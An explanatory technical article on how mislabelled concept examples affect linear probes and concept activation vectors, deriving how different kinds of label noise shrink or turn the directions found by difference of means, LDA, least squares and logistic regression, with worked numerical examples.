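# How Wrong Concept Labels Affect Linear Probes and Concept Directions

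## Concept labels, linear probes and the kinds of label error

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to tell whether a human concept is present in the network's input. The concept might be "this statement is false" or "this picture contains stripes". The network processes an image or a text, the researcher records the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer, and the probe learns to predict the concept from those numbers alone. The probe's weights form a vector, which researchers often interpret as the direction along which the network represents the concept. They use this vector to detect the concept in new inputs, or add it to the network's activity to change the output.

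A person or a program has to label each training example as having the concept or lacking it, and in any set of realistic size some of the labels are wrong. Their effect on a probe depends on both how many there are and which inputs they fall on, so the vocabulary for label errors has to distinguish the number of errors from their distribution across inputs.

### Activations, labels and the frozen network

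An activation, written h, is the vector of numbers a network computes for an input at a chosen layer. These vectors can be very long. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, produces 100,352 numbers per image (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). A language model computes a separate activation for each token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher also has to pick a token or combine several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the last token of each prompt, because by then the model has read everything before it. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included telling whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page.

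A concept label is 1 if the concept is present in the input and 0 if it is not. Each input has a true label y and a recorded label ỹ. The probe trains on ỹ, and for most examples nobody checks y.

The network stays frozen throughout, meaning that its weights do not change. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. Language models are also kept frozen when they are probed. For instance, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes training probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without updating the model's parameters.

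Training a whole network on wrong labels can change its internal representation to fit them. Training a linear probe leaves the network frozen, so the activations are the same whether the labels are right or wrong. Label errors can therefore affect only the probe's weight vector w and its additive constant b.

### Four ways to compute a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. To get one for stripes, an analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the CAV is the vector at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side. People now also use the term for any concept direction computed from examples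 with and without the concept. Most CAVs are computed with one of four methods.

The simplest is the difference of means. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

Δ = μ1 − μ0

The symbol Δ stands for the result when the labels are correct. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this vector the mass-mean direction, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) calls it DiffMean, and PatternCAV is the same vector. FastCAV (Schmalwasser and colleagues) subtracts the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of the negative examples. This changes the vector's length (halving it if the two sets are equal in size) but not its direction.

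Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects Δ for the way activations vary within each class. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean, the LDA direction is Σ⁻¹Δ. For example, suppose the concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δ = (1, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Then Σ⁻¹Δ is proportional to (2, −1), about 27° away from Δ. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting half of it from the first cancels part of that noise. This increases the gap between the class means from 1 to about 1.15 standard deviations of the probe's score. If activations vary equally in every direction within each class, LDA returns the direction of Δ.

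Least squares treats the 0/1 label as an ordinary number and picks the w and b that minimise the sum of (y − w·h − b)² over the examples. It looks like a different method, but with no penalty on the weights it gives the LDA direction. With π for the share of positives, the solution is

w = (Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ)⁻¹ π(1 − π)Δ

and the extra ΔΔᵀ term affects only the length of the result, so w is still proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. In high dimensions researchers usually add a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of w, to keep the weights small. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that with classes of equal size and a large λ the ridge solution becomes approximately a multiple of the difference of means. So λ works as a dial, with LDA at one end and Δ at the other.

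Logistic regression, a common choice for probes on language models, models the probability of the concept as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) and picks w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the true log-odds are linear in h with slope Σ⁻¹Δ, and logistic regression finds the LDA direction given enough examples. Real probes often don't meet these conditions. When there are more dimensions than examples, a hyperplane can nearly always separate the training classes perfectly, and logistic regression without a penalty then converges toward the separator with the widest margin, which depends on the examples nearest the boundary.

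Marks and Tegmark consider this a flaw of logistic regression. In their illustration, the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not at right angles. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature, while the difference of means recovers the truth direction itself. In their experiments on LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and found directions with more causal influence on the models' outputs. So even with perfect labels, the methods don't all recover the same concept direction. A fair measure of the harm from label errors therefore compares the results of the same method on the wrong labels and on the right ones.

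### Detection, steering and sensitivity tests

To detect a concept, Wu and colleagues score each activation h by the dot product h·w and use the highest token score as the score for the whole text. A threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. To steer the model, they use the same vector, replacing each h with h + c·w as the model generates text, where c sets the strength. They first scale w to length 1, so only its direction and the choice of c matter, not its original length.

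Kim and colleagues also used CAVs in a method they named TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the stripes vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the network encodes stripes at all, which the classifier's accuracy measures, from whether it uses stripes to recognise zebras, which the TCAV score measures. Wrong labels can affect both measures, because both depend on the same labelled examples.

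### Three kinds of label noise

Two flip rates describe how often a labelling process makes errors. The rate ρ1 is the chance that it labels a truly positive example as negative (a miss), and ρ0 is the chance that it labels a truly negative example as positive (a false alarm). The three standard kinds of label noise differ in what these rates may depend on.

Under symmetric noise, ρ1 and ρ0 are equal and don't depend on the input, so every label is equally likely to be wrong. Experimenters like this noise because they can produce it with a random number generator. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, flipped a randomly chosen fraction of the training labels, in eleven steps from none to half, and left the test labels unchanged.

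Class-dependent noise lets ρ1 and ρ0 differ, but every input of the same true class has the same chance of being mislabeled. Suppose a volunteer tags holiday photos that contain a dog, using a form where "no dog" is ticked by default, and skips one photo in five at random. The skipped photos keep the "no dog" label, which is wrong only for those that contain a dog, so ρ1 = 0.20 and ρ0 = 0.

With input-dependent noise, examples of the same class can have different chances of being mislabeled. For example, someone who sorts customer reviews into complaints and non-complaints will catch the furious complaints and miss many of the polite ones. The flip rates are then functions of the input, ρ1(x) and ρ0(x).

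These definitions follow *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), which calls the last two "class-conditional" and "instance-dependent". Sorting real cases into these categories takes some judgement. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as a typical source of class-dependent noise, because workers confuse similar classes, and medical diagnosis from images as the typical input-dependent case. The second example is convincing, but the first is an approximation at best, because a worker who confuses wolves with huskies surely does so more on some photos than on others.

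Overall flip rates cannot show whether label noise depends on the input. Two sets of labels can have the same average miss rate over the true positives and the same average false-alarm rate over the true negatives, even if the errors in one set fall at random and the errors in the other all fall on polite complaints.

### Where the errors come from

Human annotators get tired, lack expertise or face examples that have no clear answer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people check language-model answers against long reference documents for hallucinations (claims that the documents contradict or do not support). They collected up to six annotations per example because even a careful reader can miss a small unsupported claim in a long document. Some labels are also open to dispute in established public datasets such as CoLA,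 a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not.

Keyword rules are a cheaper way to label text. A rule might mark a message as medical advice whenever it contains "dose" or "symptoms", which wrongly includes a complaint about "a dose of bad luck" and misses "take two of these before bed". The rule always gives the same text the same label, whatever the true label is, so its errors are an extreme case of input-dependent noise. For any text, one of ρ1(x) and ρ0(x) is 1 and the other is 0, so they always sum to 1. The input-dependent theory in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires that sum to be below 1 for every input. A plain keyword rule never meets this condition, and neither does a language model that always gives the same text the same label.

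Language models now do much of the labelling. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-documented case among probe studies. It describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, produced the training labels by extracting the entities from each text and looking for evidence. To audit the labels, Obeso and colleagues planted known factual errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages and ran the same labelling procedure. It caught 729 of 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, which gives flip rates of about 0.19 for ρ1 and 0.16 for ρ0.

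A person also independently labeled a random sample of 50 entities and agreed with the model on 84% of them. This figure is harder to use because, with 50 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. A single agreement rate also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, or the model's mistakes from the person's.

The planted-error figures are more informative, though I expect real hallucinations to be harder to catch than planted ones. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this. A detector they trained on hallucinations that a model had produced on request reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99.6%, compared with 66–69% on hallucinations that arose naturally. Some of the false alarms may also have occurred because Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated when the labelling model found too little evidence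 to decide.

A fourth source of label error is labelling generated examples by the instructions used to produce them, without checking the text. In *AxBench*, a language model is told to include the concept when writing positive examples, and the negative examples are ordinary responses to unrelated instructions. This produces a false positive if the model fails to include the concept, and a false negative if the concept appears by chance in an ordinary response. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of hallucination datasets built this way. They also argue that human annotators and model judges make systematic errors on particular kinds of example, so input-dependent noise is more realistic than the random label flips that most experiments use for convenience.

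### From flip rates to contamination rates

An audit like the one with planted errors yields flip rates, because it starts from inputs whose true label is known. A probe is trained on a set of recorded positives and a set of recorded negatives, so what matters is the makeup of each set. The contamination rate α is the share of recorded positives that are truly negative, and β is the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) treats flipping and contamination as two descriptions of the same noise and leaves the choice between them to the application.

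Getting from one to the other takes the prevalence π, the share of inputs that truly have the concept, and Bayes' rule. A recorded positive is either a true positive that kept its label or a true negative that lost it, so the recorded prevalence is

π̃ = (1 − ρ1)π + ρ0(1 − π)

Dividing the second part by the whole gives α, and the same step for the recorded negatives gives β:

α = ρ0(1 − π) / π̃

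β = ρ1π / (1 − π̃)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) state the same conversion in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* and assume throughout that α + β is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the two piles have the same composition, so there is nothing to learn from them. If it is above 1, the piles' labels are in effect swapped.

The shrinkage factor, κ = 1 − α − β, is named for its effect on the difference of means. It is the share of examples labeled positive that truly have the concept (1 − α) minus the share of examples labeled negative that do (β). When all labels are correct, κ = 1.

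A labelling process might miss one true positive in five and wrongly label one true negative in twenty as positive, so ρ1 = 0.20 and ρ0 = 0.05. Many projects would accept those rates. The comparison below shows their effect on 10,000 inputs when the concept is fairly common and when it is rare.

| | π = 0.20 | π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 2,000 | 100 |
| True positives recorded as positive | 1,600 | 80 |
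| True positives recorded as negative | 400 | 20 |
| True negatives recorded as positive | 400 | 495 |
| All recorded positives | 2,000 | 575 |
| α | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Share of all labels that are correct | 92% | 95% |

With the common concept, four in five recorded positives are real. With the rare one, about six in seven are false, although the process is no worse than before and the overall accuracy of the labels has gone *up*. Anyone who checks only the overall accuracy will see an improvement. The two formulas combine into one that locates the trouble:

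κ = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · π(1 − π) / (π̃(1 − π̃))

The first factor is 0.75 in both columns. The second is 1 for the common concept, because misses and false alarms happen to cancel, so the recorded prevalence equals the true prevalence. For the rare concept, the recorded prevalence is 5.75%, nearly six times the true prevalence, so the second factor is 0.18.

Catching more of the true positives would barely lower α. Even if the process missed none of them, α would fall only from 0.86 to 0.83. Bringing α back to 0.20 at a prevalence of 1%, with ρ1 still at 0.20, requires a much lower false-alarm rate, with ρ0 at about 0.002, or one false alarm in 500 true negatives.

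Balancing the training set does not help either. Probe builders commonly draw equal numbers of positives and negatives (Wu and colleagues use 72 of each per concept), but when they draw from recorded labels, the share of wrong labels within each class stays the same. Since 86% of the recorded positives are false, about 86% of the positives in the balanced set will be false too, and α, β and κ do not change.

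The same formulas apply to the flip rates that Obeso and colleagues measured. If a fifth of the entities in a text were invented (a prevalence chosen here for comparison, not one they report), α would be about 0.44, β about 0.05 and κ about 0.51. The miss rate is almost the same as in the table, but the false-alarm rate is three times as high, which alone lowers κ from 0.75 to about 0.5.

Rarity has the opposite effect when only the negative set contains errors. In the original CAV recipe, the analyst picks the striped photos by hand and uses random photos as negatives, some of which contain stripes. Menon and colleagues treat this as a special case with α = 0 and β = π. If one random photo in a hundred has stripes, κ is 0.99.

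## Why class-dependent errors shrink the concept direction without turning it

The labelling errors in the earlier table (ρ1 = 0.20, ρ0 = 0.05) shorten the concept direction without turning it, provided that they fall at random within each class and there are unlimited examples, so that there is no sampling error. This follows almost directly from algebra for the difference of means, LDA and least squares, but for logistic regression it depends on how the activations are distributed.

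### The difference of means

When errors depend only on the true class, the true negatives that end up among the recorded positives are a random sample of all true negatives, so their mean activation is μ0. The recorded positives are a mixture of 1 − α true positives and α true negatives, and the recorded negatives are a similar mixture with β. Their means are

μ̃1 = (1 − α)μ1 + αμ0

μ̃0 = βμ1 + (1 − β)μ0

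and subtracting the second from the first gives

μ̃1 − μ̃0 = (1 − α − β)(μ1 − μ0) = κΔ

In that table, κ was 0.75 for the common concept (20% prevalence) and 0.14 for the rare one (1%). The rare concept's vector is much shorter, but if a researcher scales both vectors to length 1 before steering, each matches the scaled vector that correct labels would have given.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, prove a similar result for symmetric noise in one line. They write the labels as +1 and −1 and average the product of label and activation over all examples. Flipping a random share ρ of the labels is like mixing 1 − ρ of the original data with ρ of a copy in which every label is reversed. The copy's average is exactly the negative of the original, so the mixture's average is 1 − 2ρ times the original. They also consider replacing part of the data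 with arbitrary other data, which adds a second vector that can point anywhere. Random flips are harmless to the direction because the vector they add points straight backwards.

Their average, however, equals πμ1 − (1 − π)μ0, which is a multiple of the difference of means, Δ, only if the classes are equal in size or the activations have been centred (shifted so that their overall mean is zero). Without centring, unequal flip rates can turn the average away from Δ even when the classes are equal in size. For example, if μ1 = (1, 3) and μ0 = (0, 3), with equal classes, correct labels give an average of (0.5, 0), which is parallel to Δ. With ρ1 = 0.20 and ρ0 = 0.05, the average becomes (0.3, −0.45), about 56° away, because the 3 that both classes share no longer cancels. The difference of means subtracts one group's mean from the other's, so the shared part always cancels.

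### LDA and least squares

LDA multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, and wrong labels do change that covariance. The recorded positives now contain two clusters whose centres are Δ apart, which adds α(1 − α)ΔΔᵀ to their covariance. The recorded negatives gain β(1 − β)ΔΔᵀ. Pooling the two groups gives

Σ̃ = Σ + cΔΔᵀ, where c = π̃α(1 − α) + (1 − π̃)β(1 − β)

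The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after adding a term like ΔΔᵀ to it, then gives the LDA direction on the recorded labels:

Σ̃⁻¹κΔ = κ / (1 + cΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) · Σ⁻¹Δ

Everything in front of Σ⁻¹Δ is a single number. So LDA shrinks more than the difference of means does, but it doesn't turn either.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, with Δ = (1, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, correct labels give the LDA vector (1.33, −0.67). At a prevalence of 20%, the error rates above give c = 0.07, so the variance of the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.07 and the rest of the covariance stays the same. The LDA vector becomes (0.91, −0.46), which is about 31% shorter but has the same direction, since its second entry is still minus half its first.

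This result holds even if the two classes have different covariances. Σ can be the average of their covariances weighted by prevalence, because relabelling doesn't change how many examples of each true class the set contains. But if the set is balanced after labelling, the errors do change the share of each true class. For the concept with 1% prevalence, a training set with equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives contains only about 7% true positives, whereas a balanced set with correct labels would contain 50%. Almost all of Σ then comes from the true negatives. If the true positives vary in a different pattern, the LDA direction changes, even though the errors were random within each class. The direction of the difference of means doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the covariance.

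Least squares gives the same direction as LDA when there is no penalty, but a separate derivation also covers the ridge penalty. The least-squares weights are

w = (Cov(h) + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

where I is the identity matrix and λ = 0 means no penalty. The first factor doesn't involve the labels at all. For the second, note that among inputs with activation h, the expected recorded label is

P(ỹ = 1 | h) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) P(y = 1 | h)

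The constant ρ0 doesn't affect a covariance, so

Cov(h, ỹ) = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) Cov(h, y)

and the whole weight vector shrinks by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. This requires nothing of the activations beyond finite variances. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, derive the symmetric case, where the factor is 1 − 2ρ, and credit an earlier proof to Manwani and Sastry (2013).

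The prevalence doesn't appear in this factor. With the same error rates, the least-squares weights keep 75% of their length even for the rare concept, while the difference of means keeps only 14%. So the length of a probe's weight vector is a poor guide to how bad the labels are, unless you know which method produced it.

The ridge result compares two fits with the same λ. But researchers often choose the λ that best predicts held-out labels, and wrong labels may lead them to a different value. Changing λ moves the solution between LDA and the difference of means, which can change the direction.

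### Logistic regression

When ρ0 = 0.05 and ρ1 = 0.20, the equation for P(ỹ = 1 | h) keeps the probability of a positive recorded label between 0.05 and 0.80, however clear the example. A logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so the logistic model is wrong for the recorded labels even if it is exactly right for the true ones. Statisticians call this a misspecified link, where the link is the curve that connects the score w·h to the probability.

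The direction still stays the same if both classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the running example shows why. Its LDA score is s = h₁ − ½h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two coordinates. Within each class, s and h₂ are uncorrelated, and therefore independent because they are jointly Gaussian. The distribution of h₂ is also the same in both classes. So once s is known, h₂ carries no information about the true label. It carries none about the recorded label either, because the errors depend only on the true label.

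Any linear probe on these activations can be written as a·s + c·h₂ + b. If c isn't zero, c·h₂ adds random noise, unrelated to the label, to every score. The logistic loss is convex (it curves upwards), so by Jensen's inequality this noise can only raise the average loss once the intercept b has absorbed the noise's mean. The best probe therefore has c = 0 and weights proportional to (2, −1), whether the labels are right or wrong. The argument requires an intercept but works for any convex loss, including the hinge loss that support vector machines (SVMs) use.

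The general result goes back to Li and Duan (1989). *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* (Eftekhari, Banerjee and Ritov, 2019) discusses their work. The result requires that the average activation among inputs with a given score change linearly with the score. Elliptical distributions, such as a single Gaussian, meet this condition for every direction. Two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance don't together form an elliptical distribution, but they meet the condition for Σ⁻¹Δ, the direction that matters here.

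Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give a short proof for least squares when all the inputs come from one Gaussian. They split each coordinate into a multiple of the true score and an independent remainder, as in the example above, so least squares recovers the true direction under any link that is monotone and not constant. The recovered vector's length is proportional to the covariance between the score and the link's output. Wrong labels multiply the range of the link's output by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, so the vector shrinks by the same factor.

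Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so wrong labels can turn the direction that logistic regression finds. Each example's influence on the fit depends on how far its predicted probability is from its label. Wrong labels make the fitted probabilities less extreme, which changes the relative influence of different examples. If the activations have an irregular shape, this can change which direction fits best.

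According to Eftekhari and colleagues, Li and Duan also derived upper bounds on the resulting bias for convex losses. The bounds depend on how far the inputs are from satisfying the linearity condition. Eftekhari and colleagues suggest a check that would also apply to probes. The researcher estimates the direction on half of the data, sorts the other half by score, and checks whether the average activation moves in a straight line as the score rises.

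### How random flips can turn logistic regression

*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) restates a theorem from Long and Servedio's 2010 paper that shows how bad the turn can be. The theorem applies to convex potentials, which are smooth convex losses, such as logistic loss, that fall towards zero as an example's score becomes more confidently correct. For any such loss and any symmetric flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a set of three points that a line separates perfectly with correct labels, but on which minimising the loss with flipped labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time.

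Van Rooyen and colleagues describe the example with three points, (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. All three are positive, and the third has half the total weight. The classifier has no intercept, because with one it could call everything positive and the example would be trivial. Probes normally have an intercept, but the example still works for them if each point gets a mirror image across the origin, labelled negative. The best intercept is then zero by symmetry, and the problem is otherwise the same.

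The comparison below uses this mirrored version with γ = 0.05, unlimited data and no penalty. Angles are measured from the direction (1, 0), which classifies every point correctly.

| Method | Angle, correct labels | Angle, 10% flipped | Errors, correct labels | Errors, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0° | 50° | none | half |
| Least squares and LDA | 62° | 62° | half | half |
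| Difference of means | 7° | 7° | none | none |

With correct labels, logistic regression can increase the first weight without limit, which puts every point on the right side of the boundary. Once a tenth of the copies of (1, 0) are mislabelled, a large first weight produces a large loss on those copies, because the point is so far from the origin. The first weight therefore stops at about 2.9. That leaves the points near the origin with scores close to zero, and the fit compensates by raising the second weight to about 3.5. This raises the score of (0.05, 0.25) but pushes (0.05, −0.05), which makes up half the data, onto the wrong side.

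Although these errors are as random as label errors can be, they turn the direction by 50°. The data are contrived, since a quarter of each class lies twenty times as far from the boundary as the rest, but they show that class-dependent noise can change a logistic probe's direction.

The least-squares row shows the opposite problem. Label errors don't change its direction at all, as the algebra requires, but that direction gives a poor classifier even with correct labels.

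### The unhinged loss

van Rooyen and colleagues looked for a convex loss that escapes Long and Servedio's theorem. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − v), where v is the score times the label (+1 or −1), so it stops rewarding an example once v reaches 1. They removed the stop and called the result the unhinged loss:

loss = 1 − v

It has no lower limit, so it isn't a convex potential and the theorem doesn't apply. The loss on an example and the loss on the same example with its label flipped always add up to 2. With a flip rate of ρ, the expected loss is therefore

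(1 − ρ)(1 − v) + ρ(1 + v) = (1 − 2ρ)(1 − v) + 2ρ

This is the original loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the same classifier minimises both. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling and adding constants, no other convex loss has this property. The losses for the two labels can add up to a constant only if one equals that constant minus the other, and if both are convex, each must be a straight line.

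The method needs a penalty because its reward for confidence is unlimited, and the weights would otherwise grow forever. With a ridge penalty, the solution is a multiple of the average of label times activation. This is a centroid classifier, which scores an input by its similarity to the average positive minus its similarity to the average negative, each weighted by class size. When the classes are the same size, the solution points along the difference of means. The difference of means, the simplest way to compute a concept direction, therefore minimises the only convex loss that symmetric noise just rescales and shifts. Least squares is also convex and keeps its direction under this noise, but flipped labels change the shape of its expected loss.

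Other methods gain the unhinged loss's robustness when they are strongly penalised. A strong penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. van Rooyen and colleagues show that an SVM with a large enough penalty gives exactly the unhinged solution, and that every twice-differentiable convex potential approaches it in direction as the penalty grows. For logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept, the limiting direction is the difference of means, even when the flip rates or class sizes differ. In the three-point example, a strong enough penalty would bring the logistic direction back from 50° to about 7°.

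In their experiments on small public datasets, the unhinged classifier could do much better than least squares when many labels were wrong, but much worse when the labels were correct. On handwritten digits (0 against 7) with 40% of the training labels flipped, it got 2% of test examples wrong, compared with 31% for logistic regression and 30% for least squares. Symmetric noise cannot turn the direction that least squares finds in large samples, so the method's errors on the digits must come mostly from having a limited number of examples. On DNA sequences with correct labels, the unhinged classifier got 19% wrong and least squares only 2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the unhinged classifier did slightly better than least squares, at 22% against 28%.

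The oddest result is on housing data with only 7% positive examples. With correct labels, the unhinged classifier's AUC (the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative) was 0.31, worse than guessing. This is probably because its weight vector, 0.07μ1 − 0.93μ0, mostly reflects where the negatives are rather than how the classes differ. Subtracting the overall mean of the activations first would remove that problem.

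In a 2021 reply to this proposal, Long and Servedio accept that the unhinged loss is robust but give a case where it fails without any label errors. All the examples are again positive: a quarter of them at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). The direction (1, 0) classifies them all correctly. For any γ below about 0.09, the average of the points tilts so far towards the second group that it misclassifies the third, which is half the examples. Random label flips make this no worse, so the loss still satisfies the definition of robustness. The mirror-image trick works here too, so the difference of means fails in the same way.

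van Rooyen and colleagues had already included a milder example in an appendix, with positives at (1, 2) and (1, −4) and a negative at (−1, 1). The centroid direction is (1, −1), which misclassifies the first point, while least squares finds (1, 0) and gets all three right.

How much this matters for probes depends on how the activations vary within each class. Long and Servedio note that other researchers have found the unhinged loss reasonably accurate on natural data, and that it is closely related to a naive Bayes classifier that models each class as a spherical Gaussian. The difference of means is close to the best linear classifier when activations vary about equally in all directions within each class, but it can be a poor one when they vary much more in some directions than in others, even with clean labels.

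### Filter and pattern CAVs

Label errors are not the only reason that two CAVs for the same concept can differ, as Marks and Tegmark's illustration showed. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, study how far apart they can be with perfect labels. They call the weights of a linear classifier a filter CAV. For a pattern CAV, they reverse the regression and predict each coordinate of the activation from the label, which gives

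Cov(h, y) / Var(y)

The filter is the vector that best separates the classes. The pattern is the average change in the activations when the concept is present, which is exactly the difference of means when the labels are yes-or-no.

Their two-dimensional example starts with activations at (1, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and adds random noise with variance σ² in every direction. They then add a distractor, which is further random variation along the line (sin τ, cos τ) that has nothing to do with the concept. The pattern CAV stays at (1, 0) for every angle τ. The filter tilts away from the distractor, because doing so reduces the noise in its score. Among weight vectors whose first entry is 1, the one with the least noise has the second entry

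w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

At τ = 45° and σ² = 0.5, as in the running LDA example, this gives (1, −0.5). Random errors within each class shorten both the filter and the pattern without turning either, so the angle between them stays at 27°. The distractor causes this entire angle, so better labels would not reduce it. With less background noise the angle is larger, about 40° at σ² = 0.1.

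A second version of the example changes only the units, multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000. This multiplies the first entry of the pattern by 1,000 but divides the first entry of an unpenalised logistic filter by 1,000. A filter of (1, −0.5) would become (0.001, −0.5), almost at right angles to the concept. Rescaling the coordinates to a common size before training avoids this problem, though Pahde and colleagues say that people who train CAVs often skip that step.

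Pahde and colleagues found the same divergence in image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a printed timestamp to some skin-lesion photos and measured the true concept direction as the change in activation between copies of a photo with and without the timestamp. Across three such datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than an SVM filter was, but the filter separated the two sets of images better. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern CAV because the true direction is itself measured as a difference in activations. That is still the right measure for learning how activations change when the concept appears. Pahde and colleagues say filters may be the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present.

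In the later conference version, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) also report that pattern CAVs are more robust than filter CAVs to concept-label errors. The large-sample algebra doesn't predict this advantage over least-squares filters, because random errors within each class shrink those filters without turning them. Such errors may turn an SVM filter with a weak penalty unless the activations have a favourable shape. With a limited number of examples, any of these methods can give a distorted result depending on which labels are wrong.

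## How label errors widen the angle in finite samples

With unlimited examples, class-dependent errors multiply the difference of means by κ and don't change its direction. A real training set may have only a few hundred examples, so its class averages differ randomly from the true averages, and the estimated direction is slightly off even when every label is correct. Label errors shrink the part of the estimated difference along Δ but not the random part, so the same random error turns the estimate further from Δ.

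### The angle formula

Suppose the training set has n1 recorded positives and n0 recorded negatives, the label errors depend only on the true class, and both classes have covariance Σ. The average of the recorded positives differs from its expected value by a random vector with covariance Σ/n1. The average of the recorded negatives has an independent error with covariance Σ/n0. Subtracting one average from the other gives

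κΔ + e, where e has covariance Σ(1/n1 + 1/n0)

The expected squared length of e is tr Σ · (1/n1 + 1/n0), where tr Σ, the trace of Σ, is the sum of the variances of all dimensions. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove the special case where the positives stay fixed and only the N negatives vary, so the expected squared length is tr Σ/N.

When there are thousands of dimensions, nearly all of e lies at right angles to Δ, because Δ occupies only one of them. So κΔ and e form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the angle θ between the estimated difference of means and Δ is given by

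tan θ ≈ √(tr Σ · (1/n1 + 1/n0)) / (κ‖Δ‖)

This leaves out random variation in the share of wrong labels, which may be a little above or below α or β in a particular sample. That variation only moves the averages along Δ, so it has little effect on the angle unless κ is close to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with variance 1 within each class, and the true class means are 8 apart. With 500 recorded positives and 500 recorded negatives, e has length about √(4,096 × 0.004) ≈ 4.05. If the same share ρ of labels is wrong in both groups, κ is 1 − 2ρ.

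| Labels flipped | κ | Length of κΔ | Angle from Δ | Accuracy with the ideal threshold | Examples per class needed for 27° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 27° | 99.98% | 500 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4.8 | 40° | 99.9% | 1,389 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 68° | 93% | 12,500 |

The accuracies depend on s, the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores are Gaussian and the classes equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages and classifies a fraction Φ(s/2) of examples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2020) uses the equivalent formula for the error rate. The AUC is Φ(s/√2), a formula that *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase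 and Kriegeskorte, 2026) also gives. Since every dimension here has variance 1, s is 8 cos θ.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to direction when the classes are far apart. On a test set of 1,000 correctly labelled examples, the probe trained on clean labels would make 0.2 mistakes on average and the one trained with 20% flips about 1.1. That difference is too small to distinguish the probes, although their angles differ by 13°. Even at 68°, the AUC is 98%. The damage would be easy to see if the class means were only 3 apart, because the same three angles would then give accuracies of 91%, 87% and 71%.

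The example also shows that two accurate detectors can point in very different directions. If two teams each collect their own 1,000 examples, the random errors in their directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine between the directions is about cos² θ. This is 0.80 with clean labels and 0.14 with 40% of labels flipped. In the second case, the directions are about 82° apart, though each detector classifies 93% of examples correctly.

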